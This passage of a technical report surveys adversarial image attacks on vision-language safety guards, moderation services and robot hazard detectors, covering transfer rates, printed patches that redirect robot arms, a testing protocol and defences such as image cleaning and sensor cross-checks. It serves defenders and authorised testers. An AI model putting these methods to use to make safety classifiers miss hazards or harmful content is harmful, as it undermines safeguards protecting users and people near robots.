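| Average smoothing | 61.4% |

More than three-fifths of the attempts still succeeded against even the best of these. Blurring can also remove details that a detector needs, such as a thin wire or a small flame, so an operator would have to check its effect on sensitivity before using it.

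### Why these false alarms rarely transferred

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guards' different vision encoders. This is plausible, since they made each picture to exploit one guard's encoder. Similar safety training evidently wasn't enough for transfer, since pictures made for LlavaGuard or Qwen-Guard rarely affected the other, even though both guards come from the same project.

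Different encoders can't be the whole explanation, though, because misperception attacks made on public encoders often work on closed models. Those attacks usually use several encoders at once, whereas Shi and colleagues used one guard at a time. The attack by Yuan and colleagues also rarely worked on GPT-5.4 when they used a single encoder. In addition, Shi and colleagues targeted the guard's verdict directly, which combines a misperception attack with an output-steering attack, and the output-steering part is less likely to transfer.

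The researchers had no reason to aim for transfer either. They count low transfer as an advantage because, in their scenario, the attacker may run a competing service and doesn't want the pictures to trigger its own guard.

The figures of under 4% are good evidence that pictures made on one open guard with this method rarely trigger another. They don't show that closed guards are safe from false alarms, because the study tested none, and an attack on several public encoders produced the Tylenol picture that misled the closed Grok 4.2. A more informative test would use several encoders to make harmless pictures resemble unsafe ones, then try them on both open and closed guards.

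### The missing test of a closed hazard detector

No study found so far uses an open hazard detector to create altered images and then measures both the verdict and the location that a closed detector reports for them, though such a study may exist.

In a closely related study, *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) used a public video encoder to alter driving videos, then tested the videos on three open models. On one set of 1,000 videos, the attack succeeded 71% of the time on Video-LLaVA, 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% on Dolphins, a model made for driving. They tested no closed models.

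It also measured success by how much the wording of the descriptions changed, which is a poor substitute for a safety verdict. The measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two descriptions share by the number of different words in both together. Two invented examples show the problem:

| Before the attack | After the attack | Word overlap | Is the hazard still reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
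| "A pedestrian is crossing ahead" | "Someone is walking across the road" | 1/10 = 0.10 | Yes |
| "The robot is holding a metal bowl" | "The robot is holding a china bowl" | 6/8 = 0.75 | No |

The descriptions in the first pair overlap little, but both would warn a driver. Those in the second pair overlap heavily, but the one word that differs matters for safety. The reported rates therefore show that the videos disturbed the models' descriptions, but they don't measure how many hazards the models missed. Dolphins may be more robust than the other two models, or it may word its descriptions more uniformly.

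Measuring the location matters because an attack can make a detector report the wrong location without changing its verdict. Suppose a closed detector still answers "Unsafe" when the robot lifts the metal bowl, but identifies a mug on the counter as the hazard. A test that scores only verdicts would count this as a failed attack. Yet even if the alarm stops the robot, a person who checks the mug and finds nothing wrong may dismiss the alarm and let the robot continue.

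The missing experiment should also include attack images made using several public encoders. If it tested only images made using one open hazard detector, and these transferred as poorly as those made using one open guard, the closed detector would look safe. An attacker could still use public encoders, and images made using them have already changed closed models' verdicts on harmful pictures.

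## How to test transfer under deployment conditions

In most attack studies so far, researchers sent an altered image file directly to a model with a known prompt. A deployed detector may instead take images from a camera or an upload page, resize them, combine several frames and pass the verdict through another filter. Most of these differences make an attack harder, but some help the attacker.

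| Difference in deployment | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| The attacker doesn't know the prompt | Harder if the attack aims at a particular answer, little change if it alters what the model sees |
| Software resizes or compresses the picture | Slightly harder |
| Software smooths the picture | Clearly harder |
| A camera has to capture the change | Much harder, and usually requires a visible pattern |
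| The detector checks several frames | Hiding a hazard gets harder, causing a false alarm gets easier |
| A second filter or sensor checks the scene | Harder, unless the same change fools both |
| The owner updates the model without notice | Could go either way |
| The attacker can see the verdict | Easier |

The effect of checking extra frames depends on whether the detector fails on them together. Suppose an attack hides the metal bowl in 60% of frames, and the detector raises the alarm if any of five frames looks unsafe. If failures were independent across frames, the attack would hide the bowl in all five only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the attack fools the detector on either all five frames or none, the figure stays at 60%. Under the same alarm rule, an attack that causes a false alarm in 10% of frames would trigger the alarm 41% of the time if the frames were independent. Neighbouring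 frames are nearly identical, so the detector probably tends to fail on them together, but no study found so far isolates this effect on a safety detector.

A single bad frame can also matter more on a robot than on a website. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that one perception failure in a model that controls a robot can spread through a long sequence of actions.

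### How closely the surrogate matches the target

An attacker also has to guess how the owner trained the target. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) describes eight cases, according to whether the surrogate and the target match in the source of their training images, their architecture and their class balance (the share of training images in each class). The examples in this table are invented.

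| Case | Image source | Architecture | Class balance | Example for a kitchen hazard detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | The operator runs a public detector unchanged |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | The operator retrains it after dropping half the safe pictures |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | The operator trains another kind of model on the same public pictures |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | As C3, but with half the safe pictures dropped |
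| C5 | Different | Same | Same | The operator trains the public architecture on its own footage |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | As C5, but hazards are rarer in the footage |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | Private footage and another architecture |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | A closed detector that shares nothing with the surrogate |

In one study, researchers trained 72 small classifiers on three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, using pictures from either Bing or Google. They then ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks worked much better when the source and target models shared an architecture, and were "almost unsuccessful" when they didn't. The researchers considered changes of up to 30% of the pixel range, nearly five times the usual limit of 16/255.

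Class balance also affected transfer. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training images, the best attack could easily disguise that class as the common one, whichever surrogate it used, but disguising the common class as the rare one was extremely difficult. Hazards are often the rarer class in an operator's footage, so an attack that hides a hazard may transfer to a fine-tuned detector more easily than one that causes a false alarm. This inference extrapolates from small two-class models.

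The finding about architecture doesn't apply to attacks that use several modern vision encoders, since these attacks often work on unrelated closed models. The eight cases are more useful for describing a test than for predicting its result.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, put numbers on the loss. They attacked five detectors of faked faces with three attacks, at a budget of 9/255:

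| Attack | Same detector | Another detector | Same detector, new picture collection | Another detector, new picture collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (PGD) | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| Simplest (FGSM) | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Designed for fake-image detectors (FPBA) | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Average | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |

When attacks were moved to another detector, the success rate fell by 10 points for the strongest attack and by 17 for the average attack. The last two columns are harder to interpret. All the detectors were trained on the same collection, so these columns show the effect of changing the pictures under attack, not the training data. The success rate is also defined as the share of altered pictures that the detector gets wrong, which seems to include pictures it already got wrong. The detectors were much worse on the new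 collection even before any attack, so part of the roughly 50% success rate there is probably ordinary error.

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to the DUMB study, tested adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training set so that a model learns to resist them. The training made models more vulnerable in 20.5% of about 120,000 comparisons with optimised attacks. Cases C4 and C8 accounted for 61% of these failures, but they also made up half the test combinations. Allowing for that, the training increased vulnerability in roughly 8% to 12% of comparisons when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, and in 24% to 27% when they didn't. Most of the failures involved attacks that rarely worked anyway.

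In the deepfake study, training on all three attacks cut their average success from 85.7% to 1.1% when the attacker used the same kind of detector. When the attacker used another detector and the new picture collection, average success rose from 55.8% to 60.8%. An operator who tests a hardened detector only with attacks made on that detector will therefore measure the defence under the conditions where it works best.

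### Digital tests on closed products

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested an attack called VISTA under several conditions a deployed model would meet. The main version, which sends no queries to the target model, made GPT-5 describe the intended picture in 93% of 100 attempts, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. These figures use the lenient 0.3 threshold and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

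Rewording the prompt across four ways of asking for a description changed the rate on each model by at most 3 points, but none of the four asked for a safety verdict. When Shi and colleagues attacked guard models' verdicts directly, the older attack did 28 points worse after they switched to realistic requests.

The researchers also processed 50 altered pictures before GPT-4o and GPT-5 saw them:

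| Processing | Success on GPT-4o | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Each picture counts for 2 points, so the small differences in the first three rows mean little. Ordinary compression and resizing barely affected the attack. Averaging removed more than a third of its successes, though an attacker who expected averaging might be able to compensate for it.

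In the most realistic digital test, the researchers uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the ordinary websites for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without knowing how each site processes pictures. They report 92% success overall, compared with an average of 79.3% in their main test. The difference doesn't show that websites are easier to fool, because the researchers don't explain how they selected the 100 pictures and may have chosen ones that had already worked. The result does show that a website's hidden processing doesn't reliably stop such pictures.

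A version of VISTA that can query the target succeeded on 97% of pictures with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini and 70% with Claude at the 0.3 threshold. At the more common 0.5 threshold, it succeeded on 69%, 59% and 31%. These rates don't measure how often the models gave wrong safety verdicts.

That version also indicates how much an attacker gains by seeing the target's answers. With 121 queries per picture, costing $0.15 to $0.21, it beat the query-free version, which used an open model instead, by 4 to 6 points, but with 100 pictures that gap could be chance. With 61 queries, it did slightly worse than the query-free version. An older attack that relied much more on queries made about 800 per picture and succeeded at most 3% of the time. This evidence suggests that good surrogates matter more than access to the target's answers.

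An attacker with no account can still learn a detector's answers by watching whether a robot stops, or by uploading a picture to a site and seeing whether the site rejects it.

Two details in the VISTA study show why a tester should record exactly which model gave each answer. One of the website examples is labelled GPT-5.5, although the text describes these examples as answers from GPT-5. The older M-Attack also succeeded on only 9% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Yuan and colleagues reported a 42.1% success rate on a model of the same name in May 2026, using a stricter threshold. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The service may have changed, or the two teams may have set up the attack differently, but we can't tell which from the published rates alone.

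### Physical tests with cameras

An attacker who can't touch the image file has to change the scene. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual method, a printed pattern called an adversarial patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers attackers who can place one patch in a robot's view but can't alter the model, its training data or the instruction it receives. Some of these attackers have full access to the model, while others see only the movements it chooses.

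*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports the clearest physical result. Researchers told a real robot arm to pick up a toy bee and put a printed patch on the wall to make it pick up a watch instead. Their patch worked in 8 of 15 trials (53%), and a comparison attack worked in 4 of 15 (27%). Without an attack, the arm succeeded in every trial when told to pick up the bee and in 93% when told to pick up the watch.

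Fifteen trials are enough to show that a printed patch can redirect a robot, but not to rank two attacks. The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 75% for 8 successes out of 15, and about 11% to 52% for 4 out of 15. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

The 53% isn't a transfer rate either, because the researchers developed the patch using the robot's own responses to it. In a separate test of transfer between variants of another robot model, the success rate was at most 12%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) found stronger transfer between closely related models. Patches made on the public robot model OpenVLA-7B almost completely disabled one fine-tuned version of it.

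An attack's success also depends on the camera's distance and angle. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the attack succeeded 78% of the time from 5 metres and 56% from 10 metres, where the camera captures less of the pattern's detail. It also weakened at smaller camera pitch angles, within a tested range of 22.5° to 67.5°. These viewpoints simulated driving conditions, so the figures are not road-test results. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds, which is usually too little time to brake. Testers should measure success at the distance where a detection is needed, even if the attack works better closer up.

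There is even less physical evidence for closed models. *PhysPatch* (2025) shows a patch that made GPT-4o report a stop sign that wasn't there, and separately describes a real-world demonstration on a driving system. That demonstration is a single chosen case, so it shows the attack is possible but doesn't give a success rate.

### A protocol for an authorised tester

1. **Get the owner's permission and define the attacker.** State whether the attacker can change the file or only the scene, whether they can see the verdict, and which of the eight DUMB cases applies. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many such attacks are too unlikely to justify the cost of a robust model, so the tester should also ask whether anyone would plausibly try this one.
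2. **Record the set-up.** Write down the date, the model version, the prompt, the image processing and whether the test used a website or a programming interface. Rerun a small fixed set of pictures at the start and end of the test. If the answers shift by more than they do between ordinary repeats, the service may have changed.
3. **Run the unaltered pictures several times.** Include hazardous and safe scenes. Use only hazards that the detector reliably catches to test hiding, and only safe scenes that it reliably passes to test false alarms.
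4. **Run a control.** Add random noise of the same size as the attack to the same pictures. In a physical test, put up an ordinary printed picture of the same size in the same place.
5. **Run the attack twice.** Send the altered pictures straight to the model, then through the whole deployed system. The difference is the loss caused by deployment.
6. **Score the verdict and the location separately.** Count hidden hazards, false alarms, and correct alarms that point to the wrong object.
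7. **Have people check a sample.** They shouldn't know how the automatic judge scored each answer. In the VISTA study, human majority votes agreed with the judge on 93.7% of 300 answers.

The control matters because plain noise can also change verdicts. In their 2026 audit of commercial moderation services, Alecci and colleagues took pornographic pictures that each service had flagged and turned scattered pixels black or white. The altered pictures were still fairly similar to the originals, but Amazon's service now passed 46% of the ones it had flagged, Google's 32% and OpenAI's 30%. This noise was far more visible than a change of 16/255, so a control limited to 16/255 would probably have a smaller effect, but the tester has to measure it.

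Suppose a detector reliably catches 160 hazardous scenes. Random noise makes it miss 8 of them, and the attack makes it miss 64. The attack's success rate is 40%, of which noise alone could account for 5 percentage points.

The rule for combining repeated runs can also create false successes. Suppose a detector misses a hazard in 5% of runs without any attack. If the tester runs each altered picture five times and counts at least one miss as a success, 23% of pictures will count as successes by chance. Requiring at least three misses reduces this to about 0.1%. The one-miss rule may be right for a robot that could cause harm after a single miss, but the tester then needs to apply it to the clean and noisy pictures too.

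### How many attempts are enough

If an attack never works in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, all 100 attempts would fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), so the test can't rule it out with 95% confidence. In general, if none of n attempts succeeds, the highest rate still consistent with the result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. An attacker who makes k independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 20 attempts at 3%, that is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

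| Test attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 46% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

These figures assume the attempts are independent, which is harder to achieve than it looks. Ten pictures with ten prompts each make 100 attempts, but if the prompt hardly affects the result, they provide little more information than 10 independent attempts. After 10 failures, the attack's true success rate could still be 26%.

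The attacker's tries may not be independent either. A 3% average could mean that each try has a 3% chance of success in every scene, or that the attack always works in 3% of scenes and never works in the rest. In the second case, 20 tries at hiding the same metal bowl would still succeed only 3% of the time, while one try in each of 20 different scenes would succeed at least once 46% of the time. To tell these cases apart, a tester should make several different altered versions of each scene and report both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenes in which at least one did.

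## How to choose and protect a detector

The choice between an open and a closed model depends mostly on what the operator needs to do with the detector, such as retrain it, adjust its alarm threshold or keep its images private. This is because neither kind is consistently better at finding hazards, and attacks developed on public encoders often work on both.

### What each kind offers

| Need | Open-weight model | Closed service |
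|---|---|---|
| Teach it the site's own hazards | The operator can fine-tune it | Only if the company allows it |
| Adjust the alarm threshold | The operator can read the probabilities behind the verdict | Only if the company supplies a usable score |
| Look for signs of an attack inside the model | Possible | Not possible |
| Keep the same version | As long as the operator likes | Until the company changes or retires it |
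| Know how software resizes the image first | Yes | Usually not |
| Keep images on site | Yes | No |
| Maintain the model and its hardware | The operator's job | The company's job |

Fine-tuning is the best-supported advantage of open models, since small ones improved greatly on laboratory and home hazards after it. Privacy requirements can also rule out closed models, however accurate they are. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (Adil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, privacy and security as obstacles to using closed models on building sites, because the pictures have to leave the site.

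Adil and colleagues estimate that running a large open model locally may take several data-centre graphics cards to handle multiple cameras. Models with fewer than four billion parameters can run on a single consumer card or a small computer attached to the machine, but they make more mistakes.

Staying on one version of a model keeps old test results valid, but it also keeps the model's weaknesses. An update to a closed service may fix those weaknesses without any work by the customer, or it may introduce new ones. Claude 4.7, for example, was easier to mislead than Claude 4.6. The service may also shrink each picture before the model processes it, without the customer knowing. A small flame may then disappear, and the customer will see only the answer "Safe".

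### What public weights give an attacker

Public weights let an attacker prepare and test an attack offline, and the encoder's weights alone may be enough. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can make an image using a known open model and use it against any system with the same encoder.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, measured how much it helps to have the right encoder. They attacked the open model LLaVA with images made on four different encoders, one at a time:

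| Encoder used for the attack | Relation to LLaVA's encoder | Success on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | The same | 55.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Smaller, from the same family | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | Another family, also trained on images with text | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | Another family, trained on images alone | 19.6% |

Keeping fine-tuned weights private doesn't solve this if the base model is public. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used one set of simulated tasks to make seven adversarial patches for OpenVLA, a public robot model. On three other sets of tasks, the patches cut the robot's success rate from 53–73% to 10% or less. A second robot model, π₀, resisted some of its patches almost completely.

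Using a closed model doesn't remove the risk either, since attack images made using public encoders hid most of the harmful content that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had detected. Public weights add to the risk because they let attackers target the model directly, which can work with smaller changes to the image.

### A small open model with an object detector

Adil and colleagues tried to make small open models more accurate without retraining them. They trained YOLOv11n, a small object detector, to find workers and ten kinds of construction machine. For each picture, software then wrote a prompt that listed the type and position of every detected object and defined four kinds of hazard. The VLM received this prompt with the whole picture.

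They tested six VLMs on 1,833 construction pictures. These are the results for the two largest, with Qwen's sensitivity calculated from its published precision and F1:

| Model | Precision, alone → with detector | Sensitivity, alone → with detector | F1, alone → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.5% → 60.1% | 57.0% → 43.7% | 34.5% → 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 27.1% → 58.4% | 60% → 38% | 37.4% → 46.3% |

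The F1 scores of the other four models rose by 8 to 15 points, entirely because the models raised fewer false alarms. For every 100 real hazards, Gemma's false alarms fell from about 176 to 29, while its missed hazards rose from 43 to 56. That trade-off suits a site where a person reviews every alarm.

The list of objects may have drawn the models' attention away from anything not on it. One of the four hazard types covers exposed steel bars, loose wires and debris, none of which the object detector can recognise. GPT-4o also drafted the answer key, which one trained annotator then reviewed, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

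The VLM was the slow part, as the object detector added only 2.5 milliseconds per picture. Gemma with the detector processed 0.42 pictures a second, or one every 2.4 seconds. This is fast enough to notice a missing helmet but too slow to stop an excavator, because a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than 3 metres in that time.

### Four kinds of defence

The defences differ in what access they need and in how hard researchers have tried to break them. A test is much more informative when the attacker knows about the defence.

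| Defence | Needs the model's weights? | Tested against an attacker who knew about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the image before the encoder | No | No |
| Train the encoder on adversarial images | Yes, and retraining | Yes, with full access to the model |
| Detect attacks from internal activations | Yes, or at least the encoder | In one of the two studies below |
| Compare the image with other sensors | The encoder, for the robot method below | Yes, with one type of attack |

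#### Cleaning the image

Cleaning an image is meant to destroy the attack's pattern while leaving the objects recognisable. JPEG compression does this by discarding fine detail. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack.

The first three rows below come from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. The last two are averages calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results for their own attack, GDA, which they made on a single encoder.

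| Attack | Models attacked | Success, no cleaning | After JPEG | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Four open | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| MPCAttack | Four open | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | Four open | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| GDA | Six open | 51.2% | 35.7% | 30.6% |
| GDA | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.5% | 8.6% | 11.5% |

DiffPure removed 77% of M-Attack's successes but only 52% of PRAF-Attack's, so a defence that looks strong against an older attack may be much weaker against a newer one. On the two closed models, JPEG compression did slightly better than DiffPure, though the attack success rates were already low without a defence.

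In the first three rows, an attack counts as a success only if the model described the attacker's chosen picture, so an attack counted as a failure may still have hidden a hazard. An operator should therefore count the hazards the detector catches after cleaning, in both altered and unaltered pictures.

Random changes to the image may protect a detector better than fixed ones. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that strong random transformations raised an ordinary VLM's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially hardened models, with little loss on unaltered images. The attacker in these tests had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could look for pixel changes that still work after many of them.

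#### Training on adversarial images

With θ for the model's weights, p for the prompt, y for the correct answer, ε for the perturbation budget and L for a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, the goal of adversarial training is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

For each training picture, the software searches for the change δ that makes the answer worst. It then adjusts the weights to improve the answer for that altered picture, and repeats this with new pictures.

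Earlier projects usually hardened only the encoder and kept its output close to the original's so it would still fit an existing VLM. Malik and colleagues instead took encoders adversarially trained on very large sets of images and text, and trained the rest of the VLM to work with them. Under attacks with full access, their method beat the earlier approach by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match human ones, and by 11.7% in accuracy on questions about images.

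In the same paper, adversarial training made a VLM with an ordinary encoder worse on both altered and unaltered pictures, so an operator can't simply add some attacked images to the next round of fine-tuning and expect a safer detector.

Hardening a model against attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, even when the hardening works. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), existing methods scored 49% to 56% on unaltered images. The study's own method, R-Adapt, scored 64% to 67% and was about as robust as one of the existing methods. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a hardened version of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with natural variation. These losses matter for a household camera because it will record unusual but innocent scenes far more often than attacks.

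Suppose hardening lowers a detector's sensitivity on ordinary hazards from 86% to 78%, but raises it on attacked ones from 10% to 60%. The hardened detector then catches more hazards overall only if attackers have altered more than about 14% of them (8 / (8 + 50)). Attackers may alter that many of the violent pictures uploaded to some sites, but are very unlikely to alter that many kitchen hazards, such as pans.

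#### Detecting attacks from internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, presented an early way to use them, called NEARSIDE. They took pairs of altered and unaltered inputs, recorded the activations for each, and averaged the differences:

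d = average of (h_altered − h_unaltered)

A new input with activations h gets the score h · d / ‖d‖, which measures how far h lies along d, the direction in which attacks usually shift the model's activations. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports an attack.

This detector was right 83.1% of the time on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, and took 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA. But on one of LLaVA's three test sets, it caught only 43% of the attacks. A different threshold would have caught 87.6%, but the researchers chose it using the test results, which an operator facing a new attack wouldn't have.

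False alarms are a bigger problem than the accuracy suggests, because half the test inputs were attacks. On another LLaVA test set, the published figures imply that NEARSIDE caught 78% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 9% of unaltered inputs. If 1 upload in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct. The attacks were meant to make the model write harmful text, so the results may not apply to an image that makes the model mistake a metal bowl for a plate.

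In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a CLIP-type model to measure how well a picture matches many general phrases, whether related phrases get similar scores, and whether the scores stay stable when the picture changes slightly. A small classifier then judges whether the whole pattern looks normal. They report that the detector kept much of its performance on types of attack it hadn't trained on, and they also tested it against attackers who knew about it.

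That method needs access to an encoder, but an operator could run a public one in front of a closed service. This might work against transfer attacks, since attackers often make them on public CLIP encoders. This has not yet been shown, because the tests used attacks on the same CLIP-type model that supplied the scores.

Customers of closed services can also send several altered copies of each picture and check whether the answers disagree. Huang and colleagues tested one such method, JailGuard, with eight copies per picture and found that it was right 46% to 58% of the time, about as often as guessing.

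#### Comparing the image with other sensors

An attacker who puts a patch in front of a robot's camera can't change the readings from the sensors in its joints. Wang and colleagues use those readings to check the camera in four steps:

1. Use the joint sensors and the known shape of the arm to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture.
2. Use the encoder's output to find which parts of the picture look like a robot arm to the model.
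3. Measure how far these parts are from where the arm should be, and report an attack if the distance is too large.
4. Hide the most suspicious parts of the picture from the encoder, a few at a time, until the two locations agree or the software reaches a set limit.

The distance in step 3 is

D = √(π₁d₁² + π₂d₂² + …)

where π is each patch's share of the robot-like signal and d is its distance from the arm's expected position. If 98% of the signal is on the arm and 2% is 10 patches away, D is √(0.02 × 100), or 1.4. If an attack moves 20% of the signal to that spot, D rises to 4.5.

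In a test with a real arm, the robot put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack. With an adversarial patch in view, it succeeded in 5 of 20, and adding the defence raised this to 16 of 20. The defence detected the attack every time. In simulation, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under the seven patches from at most 10% to between 42% and 75%, and hardly changed its success rate without an attack.

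The extra sensor helped most against a natural-looking attack that added the image of a second robot arm to the scene. On OpenVLA, four of five camera-only methods did little better than chance at telling attacked frames from clean ones, while the joint-sensor check ranked an attacked frame as more suspicious than a clean one 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also designed patches to evade the check. Patches that were better at evading it disrupted the robot less, and the most evasive did about as much harm as random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack on one model and one set of tasks.

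The method needs a calibrated camera and the encoder's output, but no retraining. Its main weakness for hazard detection is that it checks only how the model represents the robot. If an attack makes the metal bowl look like a china plate to the model but doesn't change how it represents the arm, the two locations still match. To catch that, the robot would need a sensor that responds to the hazard itself, such as a metal detector in the gripper.

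### Whether two detectors are safer than one

Adding a second detector can defend against attacks, but the benefit depends on whether the two detectors fail together, as it does with several video frames. Suppose 30% of attacks fool each detector, and the system raises an alarm if either one reports a hazard. If the failures are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of attacks succeed, but if the same attacks fool both detectors, 30% still succeed.

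The important number is how often an image that fools the first detector also fools the second:

| Of the images that fool the first, share that also fool the second | Attacks that fool both |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 9% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 30% |

Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee that few images will mislead both. PRAF-Attack's images misled GPT-5.4 in 60.8% of cases and Claude 4.6 in 69.2%. These rates add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the images must have misled both models. If the failures were independent, about 42% would have misled both.

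The results on LLaVA suggest that detectors with different encoders are less likely to fail together when the attacker has used only one. But PRAF-Attack already uses several CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the encoder from a small InternVL model together. If both of an operator's detectors are public, an attacker can make an image that works on both before uploading it.

Detectors may share weaknesses beyond their encoders. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) studied attacks on 200 photographs and found that the language part of the model, rather than the encoder, determined whether a corrupted image led to a wrong answer. Two detectors with different encoders but the same language model could therefore fail on the same images. An operator should measure this overlap by sending both detectors the same attacked images, including some made using several encoders.

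Adding a second detector also changes the error rates when nobody is attacking. Suppose that, without an attack, each detector misses 10% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of safe scenes. Suppose also that 30% of attacks fool it, whether they try to hide a hazard or cause a false alarm. In each range below, one end assumes the detectors fail independently and the other assumes they fail on exactly the same cases.

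| Rule | Ordinary hazards missed | Ordinary false alarms | Attacks that hide a hazard | Attacks that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Alarm if either reports a hazard | 1–10% | 5–9.8% | 9–30% | 30–51% |
| Alarm only if both do | 10–19% | 0.3–5% | 30–51% | 9–30% |

If either detector can raise the alarm, hazards are harder to hide, but false alarms are easier to cause. Requiring both to report a hazard has the opposite effect. Disagreements can also go to a person for review. If the detectors failed independently, they would disagree on 9.5% of safe scenes, so a person would have to review 95,000 of every million safe pictures.

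### Choosing for a home robot

A home robot's camera films private rooms, its detector has to work when the internet connection fails, and a late alarm may be useless. These are good reasons to start with an open model that runs on the robot or elsewhere in the house.

1. **Set the deadline.** For each hazard, work out how long the robot has between the first visible sign and the last moment when stopping would help. Reject any detector that can't stop the robot in that time, however accurate it is.
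2. **Use simple sensors where they work.** A heat sensor or a limit on the arm's force is faster than a VLM, and a misleading picture doesn't affect it.
3. **Compare models on the robot's own footage.** Include safe scenes with the same objects. Fine-tune the best small open model and test it on homes that weren't in the training footage. If it still misses too many hazards, consider pairing a fast model with a slower one, as in HD-Guard.
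4. **Set the threshold by counting interruptions.** A robot that checks one frame a second for three hours a day checks 10,800 frames. A false alarm rate of 1% per frame would mean up to 108 pauses a day, and a second, independent detector with the same rate would nearly double that.
5. **Defend against changes to the scene first.** A printed pattern is easier to bring into a home than access to the camera's files. The joint-sensor check is the best-tested defence against such patterns, but add a sensor for any hazard that would be serious if the model misidentified an object.
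6. **Pause if either detector reports a hazard.** Let the robot resume only when both report that the scene is safe, or when a person has checked it.
7. **Freeze the version.** Repeat the safety and attack tests before installing any update.

If the household agrees to send the pictures, a closed model can still be useful for checks that aren't urgent, such as reviewing a planned task before the robot starts.

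### Choosing for an image-hosting site

An image-hosting site has more time per picture but faces a more capable attacker, who controls every pixel of the file and can see whether the site accepts it. The site also handles so many pictures that even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

1. **Write the policy and count the reviewers.** If people can check 5,000 pictures a day and the site receives a million, the detectors can send them only 0.5% of uploads.
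2. **Compare an open guard with a closed model.** Use recent uploads that people have labelled under the site's own policy. An adaptable guard such as LlavaGuard is a sensible starting point.
3. **Put the cheaper detector first.** This will often be an open guard on the site's own computers. Send doubtful pictures to a stronger model if the law and the site's privacy promises allow it. Also send it a random sample of pictures that the guard passed with confidence, because a successful attack may not look doubtful.
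4. **Clean the copy that the detector reads.** Keep the original file, and try random transformations as well as JPEG compression. Use this only if the detector still catches ordinary violations in the cleaned copies.
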